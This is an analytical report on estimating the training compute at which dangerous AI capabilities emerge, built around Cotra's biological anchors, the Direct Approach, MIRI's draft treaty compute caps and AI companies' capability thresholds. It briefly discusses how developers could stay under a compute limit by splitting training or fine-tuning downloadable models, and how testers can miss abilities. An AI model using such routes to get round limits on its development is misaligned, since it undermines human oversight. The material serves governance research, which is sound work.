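# Estimating the training compute of dangerous AI capabilities with biological anchors and the Direct Approach

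## The two compute models and the number a training limit needs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Two well-known models estimate how much compute it would take to train AI that changes the world as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, then a research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, released the first, known as biological anchors, in 2020. It bases its estimates on the computation done in brains, over lifetimes and through evolution. In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, proposed the second, the Direct Approach, which starts from how hard it is to tell a language model's text from a human's.

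People who want to limit the size of training runs by law or treaty need a different number. They need to know how much compute is enough to produce a particular dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks unaided. Whether the two existing models can be used to estimate this depends on what their parameters measure.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

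A language model has a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to make the model better at predicting text, which it takes in as tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, according to a common rule of thumb that Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) also use in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

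Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, cites a newer *New York Times* figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All of these numbers are uncertain, because companies seldom publish their training compute, and Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be off by a factor of 30. Almost none of the past year's leading models have an outside estimate. The best model is also not necessarily the one trained with the most compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models his company had released that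 year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, in many cases far less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

The usual measure of how well a language model predicts text is cross-entropy loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6. The loss is the average penalty over a large body of text, so lower is better. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because most sentences could continue in several ways. The amount by which a model's loss exceeds that minimum is its reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

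Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and they call the fitted curves scaling laws. Barnett and Besiroglu rely on one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, E the floor, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, while A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. With these exponents, ten times as many parameters cut the middle term by slightly more than half, and ten times as many tokens cut the last term by slightly less than half. Making both changes multiplies the compute by a hundred, so a hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the reducible loss. Halving it again takes another hundredfold increase. Because of this regularity, a company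 can train a few small models and forecast the loss of a large one before paying for it.

### Two estimates of the compute for transformative AI

Both models estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI. Cotra, in an interview with Filan (2021), defined it as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. Specifically, the software has to make economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles in about two and a half years instead of twenty-five. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* quotes the same definition from her draft as growth in world product of about 20 to 30 percent a year. Cotra deliberately left open what the software looks like and which tasks it performs. For her calculations, she narrowed the definition to a "transformative model", a single trained model that would bring about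 such growth if many copies of it worked across the economy.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky summarizes Cotra's question as what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do, and when that will be cheap enough for someone to try. Epoch AI's visual guide to her draft separates the compute this training would take with 2020 algorithms from the year in which a developer could afford it. The main inputs to the compute estimate are the brain's rate of computation (which Cotra puts at around 10^15 FLOP per second), the size of the model relative to the brain, and how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. She combines these in several ways and also estimates the total directly, using amounts that range from the computation in one human upbringing to the computation in all of evolution since the first neurons. The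 result is a probability distribution over training compute that Cotra told Filan spans about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). When she released the draft, she described its quantitative estimates in *Draft report on AI timelines* as "very much in flux".

Barnett and Besiroglu's method has fewer steps. They ask how low a model's loss must fall before a skilled judge can no longer reliably tell its output from a human expert's over a long stretch of text, and then use the scaling law to find the compute needed to reach that loss. Their central assumption is that indistinguishability implies competence, so a model whose scientific papers pass for real ones must be able to do what the people who write real ones do. Besides the scaling law, they need two inputs, the length of text over which the model has to pass and a factor for how much slower a human judge is than an ideal statistical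 one. The output is again a distribution over compute, but for an upper bound, since developers may find a way to competence that takes less compute than imitating people, just as a program can play superb Go without playing like a human. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on scaling laws continuing. When Barnett introduced the idea in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, he thought it would most likely turn out useless for its purpose, though he suspected the existing models were worse.

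Barnett and Besiroglu say that, in theory, the Direct Approach works for any task in which a model produces a sequence step by step. This is important for anyone estimating the compute needed for a narrower capability. Cotra makes no such claim for biological anchors, which she built around an AI that can do most of what a remote worker does.

### A treaty that had to name a figure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, has had to choose numbers for a compute cap. In November 2025 its governance team published a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, to postpone AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The text appears in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,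 and MIRI's *Summary* sets out the limits briefly:

| Training compute | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Developers must declare the run, obtain approval and accept monitoring |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | No post-training, meaning further training of an existing model |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | No training of any kind |

For a monitored training run, a developer would submit its code, data and an estimate of the FLOP. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run, and an international technical body could pause it. Models trained before the treaty could stay in use, however large. The ban on training would start far below the frontier. GPT-3 would fall in the monitored band, and Grok 4 took about 500 times the permitted maximum. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two capable open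 models from 2025, took four to five times that much compute.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why it sets limits on compute rather than on what AI can do. MIRI would prefer to limit abilities directly, but people learn a model's abilities only after training it, and by then it may be too late to contain the model. A developer can calculate a training run's compute beforehand, and outsiders can verify it by monitoring the chips. The paper acknowledges that compute tracks ability only roughly.

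Scher and colleagues write that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels", and MIRI's explanation extends this to superintelligence, an automated AI researcher and every other dangerous ability of note. They therefore argue for caution, comparing the situation to that of a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but has almost no idea how far away it is. Frontier models also seemed to them close to some dangerous abilities already, because AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. The treaty would also need a year or two to come into force. MIRI cites a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of ability, and suspects that the real fall is faster. At the cited rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what took between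 3 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP when they wrote.

For practical reasons, the drafters also wanted the monitored threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. They checked the ban against the largest cluster that could go unregistered, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

These are good reasons for a low number if one shares MIRI's view of the stakes, but they are not an estimate of the training compute at which danger begins. MIRI itself describes the strict threshold as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available before the treaty. MIRI lacked an estimate of the onset compute of a dangerous capability, which is the smallest training compute at which developers can reach that capability with the methods of a stated date.

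MIRI considered getting such a number from scaling laws and found two obstacles. The first is that a scaling law predicts loss, which does not by itself measure abilities related to weapons or hacking, so loss has to be linked to real abilities. MIRI mentions indistinguishability as one way to do this, with Barnett and Besiroglu as the example. Another is to correlate loss or compute with scores on standard tests, but those scores then have to match real use, which MIRI calls notoriously difficult. The second obstacle is that a scaling law holds for fixed algorithms and data quality, and both are improving fast.

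The need to tie a limit to real abilities looks stronger now than when MIRI wrote. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss. He points out that loss after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve science problems and write code. Those effects can be large. According to figures from his article relayed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, about 0.904, so a limit on loss would have treated them alike, even though they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability.

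Algorithmic progress is a problem for biological anchors too, because Cotra's compute estimate is for the algorithms of 2020. MIRI concedes that scaling laws might allow solid predictions if a halt had really stopped progress in algorithms and data. But the drafters must set the cap before that progress has stopped, and so before anyone can calculate it. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the online commenter backslashN (2026) concluded from McCandlish's statement about Claude that clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough for dangerous training. A reply in the same thread cautions that McCandlish was talking about most of the year's models, so the strongest may well have used more compute. Even 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times the level at which MIRI's ban begins, so McCandlish's statement does not by itself show that a permitted run could produce dangerous abilities.

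### From one target to another

Cotra's distribution was wide, but it was precise enough for Open Philanthropy's purpose. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether transformative AI within ten to twenty years was plausible, with a probability in the tens of percent, because the answer would change which grants it made. MIRI's scheme requires a more precise estimate. Its thresholds, from the first monitoring to the complete ban, span only two orders of magnitude, so an estimate spread over 22 orders of magnitude can't be used to choose between the lowest and the highest.

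The two models also estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, while a training limit depends on the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. A model might give a novice decisive help with a pathogen without changing world economic growth, so far less compute than transformative AI requires may be ample for the harm a treaty is meant to prevent. A treaty drafter also cares most about the smallest training run that could produce such a model. Even a correct upper bound of 10^30 FLOP for some ability doesn't rule out the ability appearing at 10^23.

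None of this rules out retargeting, which means reusing a compute model built for transformative AI to estimate onset compute for a narrower capability. Each model has separate parameters, and changing the target may affect them differently. The test for each parameter is whether it has a definite meaning for the new target, whether its value changes with the target, and whether anyone can measure it.

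Adapting either model to a dangerous capability requires first checking that each parameter still means something, because a value can be entered in a spreadsheet even if it refers to nothing. The total computation in evolution is a definable quantity when the target is something like a human mind, which evolution produced, but it is much less clear how much evolution corresponds to the skill of writing malicious software. If a parameter is still meaningful, its value may or may not need to change. The exponents of a scaling law describe how a family of models learns a body of text, so for the same models and text they stay the same whether a regulator fears toxins or cyberattacks. The length of text over which a model must pass for human does depend on the task, so someone has to produce a new value for it.

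How useful a new value is depends on how well it can be measured. Barnett and Besiroglu describe an experiment to measure how slow human judges are, in which volunteers uncover a text word by word and stop once they are 90 percent sure whether a person or a model wrote it. They have no comparable procedure for the length of text that a given task requires, and they call the choice "extremely speculative". A retargeted model still includes a parameter of that kind, but the parameter's uncertainty carries over directly to the estimate of onset compute.

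## What counts as the onset of a dangerous capability

Any estimate of the compute at which AI becomes dangerous has to start by specifying what the AI must do, for whom and how reliably. For example, people use "dangerous cyber capabilities" to describe both spotting a careless error in a hobbyist's program and breaking into a bank's network unaided. A small model may be able to do the first, but the second may take a far larger one.

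### What a specification has to fix

The task needs a clear end point. A model may be able to explain how a toxin works long before it can help anyone make one, so the two abilities have different onsets. The specification also has to state how much expertise the user has, because users supply some of what the model lacks. A trained virologist, for example, would catch mistakes that a novice would follow.

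The onset also depends on what help the user would have without the model. Let q be the user's probability of success with the model and q₀ the probability without it. If the question is what AI can do alone, q only has to reach some chosen level, but if the question is what the model contributes, the increase from q₀ to q matters. Suppose a novice has a 2 percent chance of success without the model and a 10 percent chance with it. That is a fivefold increase, but only eight percentage points. A regulator who draws the line at a fivefold increase would say the capability has arrived, while one who draws it at an increase of 20 percentage points would wait for a better model, which would probably take more compute to train.

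Finally, a definition of onset has to specify how many attempts the user gets, how long the model may work on each and which tools it has. Suppose a model breaks into a certain system in one attempt out of a hundred. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, and in three hundred attempts it is about 95 percent. An attacker who can pay for three hundred attempts and can tell when one has worked will probably get in. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so repetition helps less than this calculation suggests. It helps very little when each attempt takes months in a laboratory.

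Once these details are settled, a model has the capability if it gives this user the required chance of success within the allowed effort. Onset compute then has a definite value for a stated date.

The existing thresholds closest to such specifications are those in AI companies' safety policies. Each describes an ability that obliges the company to add safeguards. For biological risks, companies mostly define thresholds by ability rather than compute, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The table compares seven thresholds from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

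| Threshold | User | Compared with | Required result | Run-time effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Anthropic itself | Its research staff | Full replacement of the staff | Cost within a factor of five |
| OpenAI, "Critical" cyber capability | None needed | Not given | Working attacks on "many" hardened systems | Tools allowed, no budget given |
| Google, cyber attack | Not given | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Not given |
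| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background | Not given | "Significantly help" | Not given |
| OpenAI, "High" biological capability | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance | Not given |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | People with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Not given |
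| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team | Best AI models of 2023 | Replacement of a scarce specialist | Not given |

None of these definitions contains a success rate, and only the one for AI research limits run-time effort. The companies wrote them to decide when to add safeguards, and expert judgement can fill the gaps in those decisions. The gaps matter more when estimating training compute in FLOP. The wording also changes. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop its framework further.

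### Replacing a skilled worker

Automated AI research comes closest to the target of the original compute models, because the AI has to do a whole job. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. Google has a similar threshold for a model that can do all the work of any of its AI research teams at roughly the same total cost. Both definitions settle most of the details, including the task (the staff's job), the user (the company) and success (the company could do without the staff). The cost limit also caps run-time effort. But the cap is in money, so as chips get cheaper the same budget buys more attempts, and the onset can fall to a lower training compute.

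All three companies also define a threshold by the speed of progress. Anthropic's requires AI abilities overall to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, with automation as a plausible major cause. In its policy's example, a company triples its compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Twice that rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is met if a model can produce an improvement like the one from o1 to its successor o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" would also meet it. Google's threshold requires progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no figure.

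A threshold for speed can't be converted into onset compute, even when it contains a number, because speed depends on the whole company. Google expects acceleration to come more from systems of models built into its workflows than from any single model. A company with more chips for experiments might also get a larger speed-up from the same model. Under Anthropic's July 2026 revision, the threshold isn't met if AI merely makes up for a slowdown with other causes, such as a shortage of chips, so whether a given model crosses the threshold could depend on the supply of chips that year.

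The difficulty became practical in November 2026, when Anthropic concluded that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, but judged that its newest released model fell short. No finished training run marks the point at which the threshold was met, so there is no FLOP figure to record. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The definition based on replacing the staff is much more useful for estimating onset compute.

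OpenAI also has a lower threshold, "High", which a model meets if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. This threshold also depends on how the company works, but researchers could at least test a model against it by timing people on the same projects with and without the model.

### Doing one expert task

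Finding software flaws is easier to specify, because a computer can check whether an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, gives the attacker access. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if, with tools but no human help, it can find flaws unknown to a program's makers and turn them into working exploits. It must do so for flaws of every severity, in many important, well-protected real-world systems. A model also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

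The model works alone, so nobody has to specify the user's skill, but the definition leaves open how many systems count as "many", how well protected they must be and how much the attempt may cost. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which placed a model at this level in September 2026, describes the ability as one the model has "with the right tools and access". Those conditions can matter a great deal, because a model that can read a program's source code has an easier task than one that sees only the finished product. A larger budget also permits more attempts. A specification precise enough for a compute estimate might list fifty programs as they stood on a certain day, provide their source code, allow $10,000 of computing per program and require working exploits for half of them. Researchers could then test models of different sizes to find where the success rate reaches 50 percent. A smaller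 model might pass with a budget of a million dollars per program.

OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability is harder to define precisely. A model reaches it by removing bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a larger scale, for example by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this vague and points out that AI might greatly increase what human attackers can do before it automates anything. If so, a model needs less training compute to assist a skilled attacker than to replace one, and a compute cap based on OpenAI's definition would allow models that already provide dangerous assistance.

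A model crosses Google's cyber threshold when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to raise expected harm to a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. This definition is closer to what a government cares about, but it depends on facts unrelated to training, such as how many people would attack, which systems they would choose and how quickly defenders fix flaws. Google mentions automated defence as a reason for recommending only moderate security for models at this level. If defences improve, the compute needed to cross the threshold could rise even if the models' skill at finding flaws hasn't changed.

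There is also no common threshold for severe harm. The *Preparedness Framework* sets it at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, covers the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A model-enabled attack could count as severe under one of these documents but fall well below the threshold in the other.

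### Raising what a novice can do

For biological weapons, companies mostly worry about people who couldn't make them without help. The Frontier Model Forum found that six companies' policies, as of May 2025, shared roughly the same core threshold. It was whether a model significantly enables people with little scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. The quantity to estimate is therefore the difference between their success rates with the model and with only those other resources, which depends on the people and their alternatives as much as on the model. The Forum notes that nobody has settled how large a difference counts as "significant" and that each developer has to use its own judgement.

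The companies also disagree about what to compare the model with. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. In May 2025, Anthropic compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, for people with funding and up to a year to work. Its current definition has no baseline or time limit. In 2025, Amazon compared the model with other publicly available research and tools, which keep improving.

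The choice between a fixed and a moving baseline can determine whether there is an onset at all. Suppose a company releases five models in a row, and each raises a novice's chance of success by three percentage points over the last. If a regulator compares each new model with its publicly available predecessor and sets the line at ten points, none of the five crosses it. If the regulator instead uses a fixed baseline from before the first release, the fourth model crosses the line, with a total gain of twelve points. The Forum cites this kind of shift in the baseline as a reason to choose a fixed year, though it warns that a fixed baseline may become outdated as other risks and resources change. A fixed year is clearly better for estimating onset compute, because with a moving baseline the estimate depends on what other companies have already released.

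More training doesn't remove every obstacle either. The Forum points out that information may not be enough for someone who lacks a laboratory or the necessary materials. If such obstacles limit a novice's chance of success to 5 percent however good the advice, no amount of training compute will raise it to 10 percent, so there is no onset compute for that target. Nobody can responsibly test the whole task, so developers rely on substitutes such as questions about laboratory problems, exercises with experts and trials that compare volunteers with and without a model. According to the Forum, it is still unclear which combination of such evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold. In practice, an estimate for novices will be an estimate for one of these substitutes, plus a judgement about how well success on it carries over to the real task.

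Some biological thresholds concern replacing experts rather than helping novices. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers a model that would let a capable team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. The policy gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and it compares the model with the best AI of 2023. This threshold is specified more fully than the one for novices, although it too lacks a success rate. The compute needed to reach it could be quite different, because a team of scientists can do the laboratory work and correct errors, while the model has to supply rarer knowledge.

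### General models and specialised ones

Dangerous abilities are usually a side effect of training a general model to write code and answer scientific questions. OpenAI notes in its framework that the skills that protect a computer system can also help someone attack it, and that biological knowledge that leads to cures can lower the barriers to weapons. The compute used to train a general model therefore also produces many other abilities, and a model trained only for the dangerous one might need much less.

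The US government once set separate compute thresholds for general and biological models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth of the general figure and about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3. Both thresholds were to apply until the Department of Commerce set more detailed technical conditions. The lower threshold reflected a judgement that specialised biological models deserved attention at far lower compute, but the government had no measurement showing that such models become dangerous at 10^23 operations.

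A model of biological sequences might help an expert choose a protein to make, but unlike a chatbot, it couldn't talk a novice through a failed experiment. For Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, which assumes a skilled team, such a model could be an important part of the route that needs the least compute. It is of little use by itself for the novice thresholds, because novices also need explanations in ordinary language. An analyst therefore can't apply the thousandfold reduction to dangerous capabilities in general.

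A developer can also train a finished general model further on a specific subject, such as security problems, perhaps using only a small fraction of the original compute. A limit on training compute has to count both stages, or developers could stay under it by splitting up the training. But if capable models are already available for anyone to download, an attacker needs only the compute for the additional training. MIRI's draft treaty has a separate rule for this, which forbids further training above 10^23 FLOP on existing models.

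Forecasts of when a dangerous ability will appear should focus mainly on general models, since companies build those. To choose a cap, a regulator needs the onset compute, which depends on the method that needs the least compute, because a developer who wants the ability and faces a limit has a strong reason to specialise. Barnett and Besiroglu's scaling law comes from models trained on broad collections of text, so an estimate based on it describes a general model and could be far too high for a cap.

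### When developers notice

Even among general models, an ability may be possible well before anyone finds it. Suppose it first becomes possible at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a company trains models with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Perfect tests would first reveal the ability in the 10^25 model, at about three times the true onset. If the testers miss it there and find it only in the largest model, their estimate of the onset will be more than thirty times too high.

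Testers can easily miss an ability, because a model's performance depends on how they use it. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy history that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or sampling several answers and keeping the best. The company thought it unlikely that this had led it to underestimate its models by much. Google assumes that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out dangerous abilities than its own testers do, except in AI research, where it doubts that anyone will try much harder than Google. The gap between what a model can do and what testers notice may therefore be smaller for automated AI research than for hacking or weapons.

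To allow for such gaps, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the model under test and a dangerous threshold. The company dropped this figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right margin with confidence. So even a developer with full access to its own models and training records couldn't say with confidence whether a model six times larger would cross the threshold.

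Better methods can also reveal an ability in an old model. If someone in 2026 uses new tools to get a 2024 model to write working exploits, the model's training compute was enough with the tools of 2026 but may not have been enough with those of 2024. This is why onset compute needs a date, and why OpenAI treats a single round of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Caution can instead lead to an underestimate of the training compute at which a dangerous capability appears. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. That is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, but if the model lacks the capability, the true onset may require more compute than was used to train it.

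## Brain computation and model size for less than a whole mind

Most of Cotra's estimates begin with a trained model that does roughly as much computation as a human brain. A dangerous capability may need a much smaller model, and the estimated training compute falls steeply as the model shrinks. Anyone applying her method to such a capability therefore has to decide how much of the brain's computation the capability requires.

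### Cotra's formula

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculates training compute as a product:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^a

F is the computation that the trained model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, this is the time it takes to process three or four words, according to Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's draft. Measuring computation this way corrects for speed, so a model that performs a thousand times as many operations per second as a brain, but also processes data a thousand times faster, has the same F as the brain.

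H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to judge whether one version of the model does better than another. Each stretch of that length counts as one data point. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^a is the number of data points that training requires. Cotra uses about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for a, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points.

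For a transformative model, her central values are 10^16 for F and 3 × 10^14 for P, and the model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points. If each lasts one second, training takes 10^16 × 6.5 × 10^14, or 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP. That is thousands of times the figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. Longer horizons raise the total in proportion.

The formula does reasonably well on GPT-3. Each of the model's 175 billion parameters is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so it uses 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Cotra equates its 300 billion training tokens with about 3,000 years of human reading, or slightly more than three tokens a second, so GPT-3's F is about 10^12. With a one-second horizon, the formula gives 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about six times what OpenAI used, which is a small error for a formula meant to cover models more than a thousand times larger.

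### Where the central values come from

Cotra took her figure for the brain from Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy who consulted more than 30 experts. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) considers 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second a plausible range for matching what a brain can do. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10 percent.

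The main argument for 10^15 FLOP per second starts from the human brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. In her interview with Filan, Cotra explained that each synapse fires about once a second and that the estimate allows one to ten FLOP per firing. Neurons might also do complicated things internally, but the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this would make up most of the total only if each neuron did more than a thousand times as much computation as each synapse. People who find 10^15 too low mostly suspect hidden computation of this sort. Carlsmith examined many possible sources of it and found most of them implausible.

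He also tried other methods, such as scaling up from parts of the brain that machines can already imitate, and using the brain's energy supply to set a physical upper limit. These methods provide evidence that a given amount of computation is enough for a machine with the right software, which may be very hard to create. They don't give the minimum needed, because the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's.

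Cotra estimated 10^15 for the brain and 10^16 for the model. She told Filan that a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which might lower the estimate by a factor of ten. But human inventions tend to be worse than nature's by a couple of orders of magnitude. A camera, for instance, is bulkier than an eye and has fewer pixels. Combining the two adjustments, she raised the estimate by a factor of ten.

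Cotra derived the parameter count from F. Typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, which is called a forward pass. A model might need 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second to keep up with human speech, reading and reaction times. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with an F of 10^16 could have 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Cotra chose a ratio of about 30, towards the upper end, because developers have a reason to prefer models with fewer parameters, which need less data. This gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

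P is therefore not independent evidence, and any error in F carries over to it. If F and P stay in a fixed ratio, training compute grows as P × P^0.8, or P^1.8. Doubling the model size multiplies compute by 3.5. Making the model a thousand times smaller divides compute by about 250,000, or 5.4 orders of magnitude. Cotra allows about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side for the size of a transformative model relative to the brain. With everything else fixed, that uncertainty spreads the compute estimate over nearly eleven orders of magnitude. The exponent makes less difference. If data had to grow in direct proportion to parameters, making the model a thousand times smaller would lower compute by six orders of magnitude instead of 5.4.

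Even if every other input were exact, an analyst would need to know the model's size to within a factor of about 13 to place an estimate within the two orders of magnitude that MIRI's thresholds span.

### Choosing a brain for one skill

F and P have the same definitions when the target is a single skill. Anyone with access to a model that writes working exploits can count its parameters and its operations per token. The difficulty is predicting those numbers before such a model exists. Cotra's method bases that prediction on the brain.

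A subjective second has no clear meaning for a model of protein sequences, since nobody reads proteins at a natural pace, but an analyst can count operations per data point instead. The parameter count is also ambiguous for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has about 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion for each token. Entering the larger number in the formula instead of the smaller one raises the data requirement about twelvefold.

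The choice of brain matters far more than either of these details. The table keeps Cotra's ratio of F to P and shows the compute for a horizon of one second.

| Reference | F (FLOP per subjective second) | P (parameters) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole human brain | 10^16 | 3 × 10^14 | 6.5 × 10^30 |
| A tenth of it | 10^15 | 3 × 10^13 | 1.0 × 10^29 |
| A thousandth of it | 10^13 | 3 × 10^11 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
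| A brain between a bee's and a mouse's | 10^11 | 3 × 10^9 | 6.5 × 10^21 |

The whole brain is the natural choice if the AI has to do everything a skilled person does. Cotra thinks a single transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a human, because it would either take over a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of research with little help. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, full replacement of its research staff, requires much the same ability, so the whole brain fits that capability about as well as it fits transformative AI. A model that finds flaws in a fixed set of programs doesn't need to be able to learn an unrelated job such as chemistry. The whole-brain figure of 10^16 is probably enough for finding those flaws, but there is little reason to think the task requires that much.

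The estimate could instead be based on a fraction of the brain, but nobody knows which fraction to use. Suppose that what a security researcher knows about software flaws occupies a thousandth of her synapses. To use that knowledge, she also has to read code, remember what she has tried and plan her next step, which may involve half of her brain. Using a thousandth of the brain lowers the training compute estimate by a factor of 250,000, while using half lowers it by a factor of 3.5. A thousandth is too small, because a model with only that specialised knowledge couldn't read the program it was supposed to attack, but half may include a great deal that a machine doesn't need.

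In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, Marblestone, a neuroscientist then at Google DeepMind, distinguishes the computation needed to capture everything the brain does, including keeping the body in balance, from the computation needed to run a model that performs the brain's tasks. Carlsmith's estimates concern task performance, so they already leave out some of the brain's other work. Isolating the computation for a single task is difficult even for vision, which scientists understand comparatively well. ResNet-152, an image classifier that Carlsmith mentions, performs about 10^10 FLOP per image. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs that many in a hundred-thousandth of a second. But a person looking at a photograph also perceives depth, texture and much else, and it is unclear how much of the visual system's work to count as classification. Carlsmith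 gives less weight to estimates based on the visual cortex, partly because it is uncertain what that region does. It would be much harder to locate the brain computation behind a virologist's judgement about a failed experiment.

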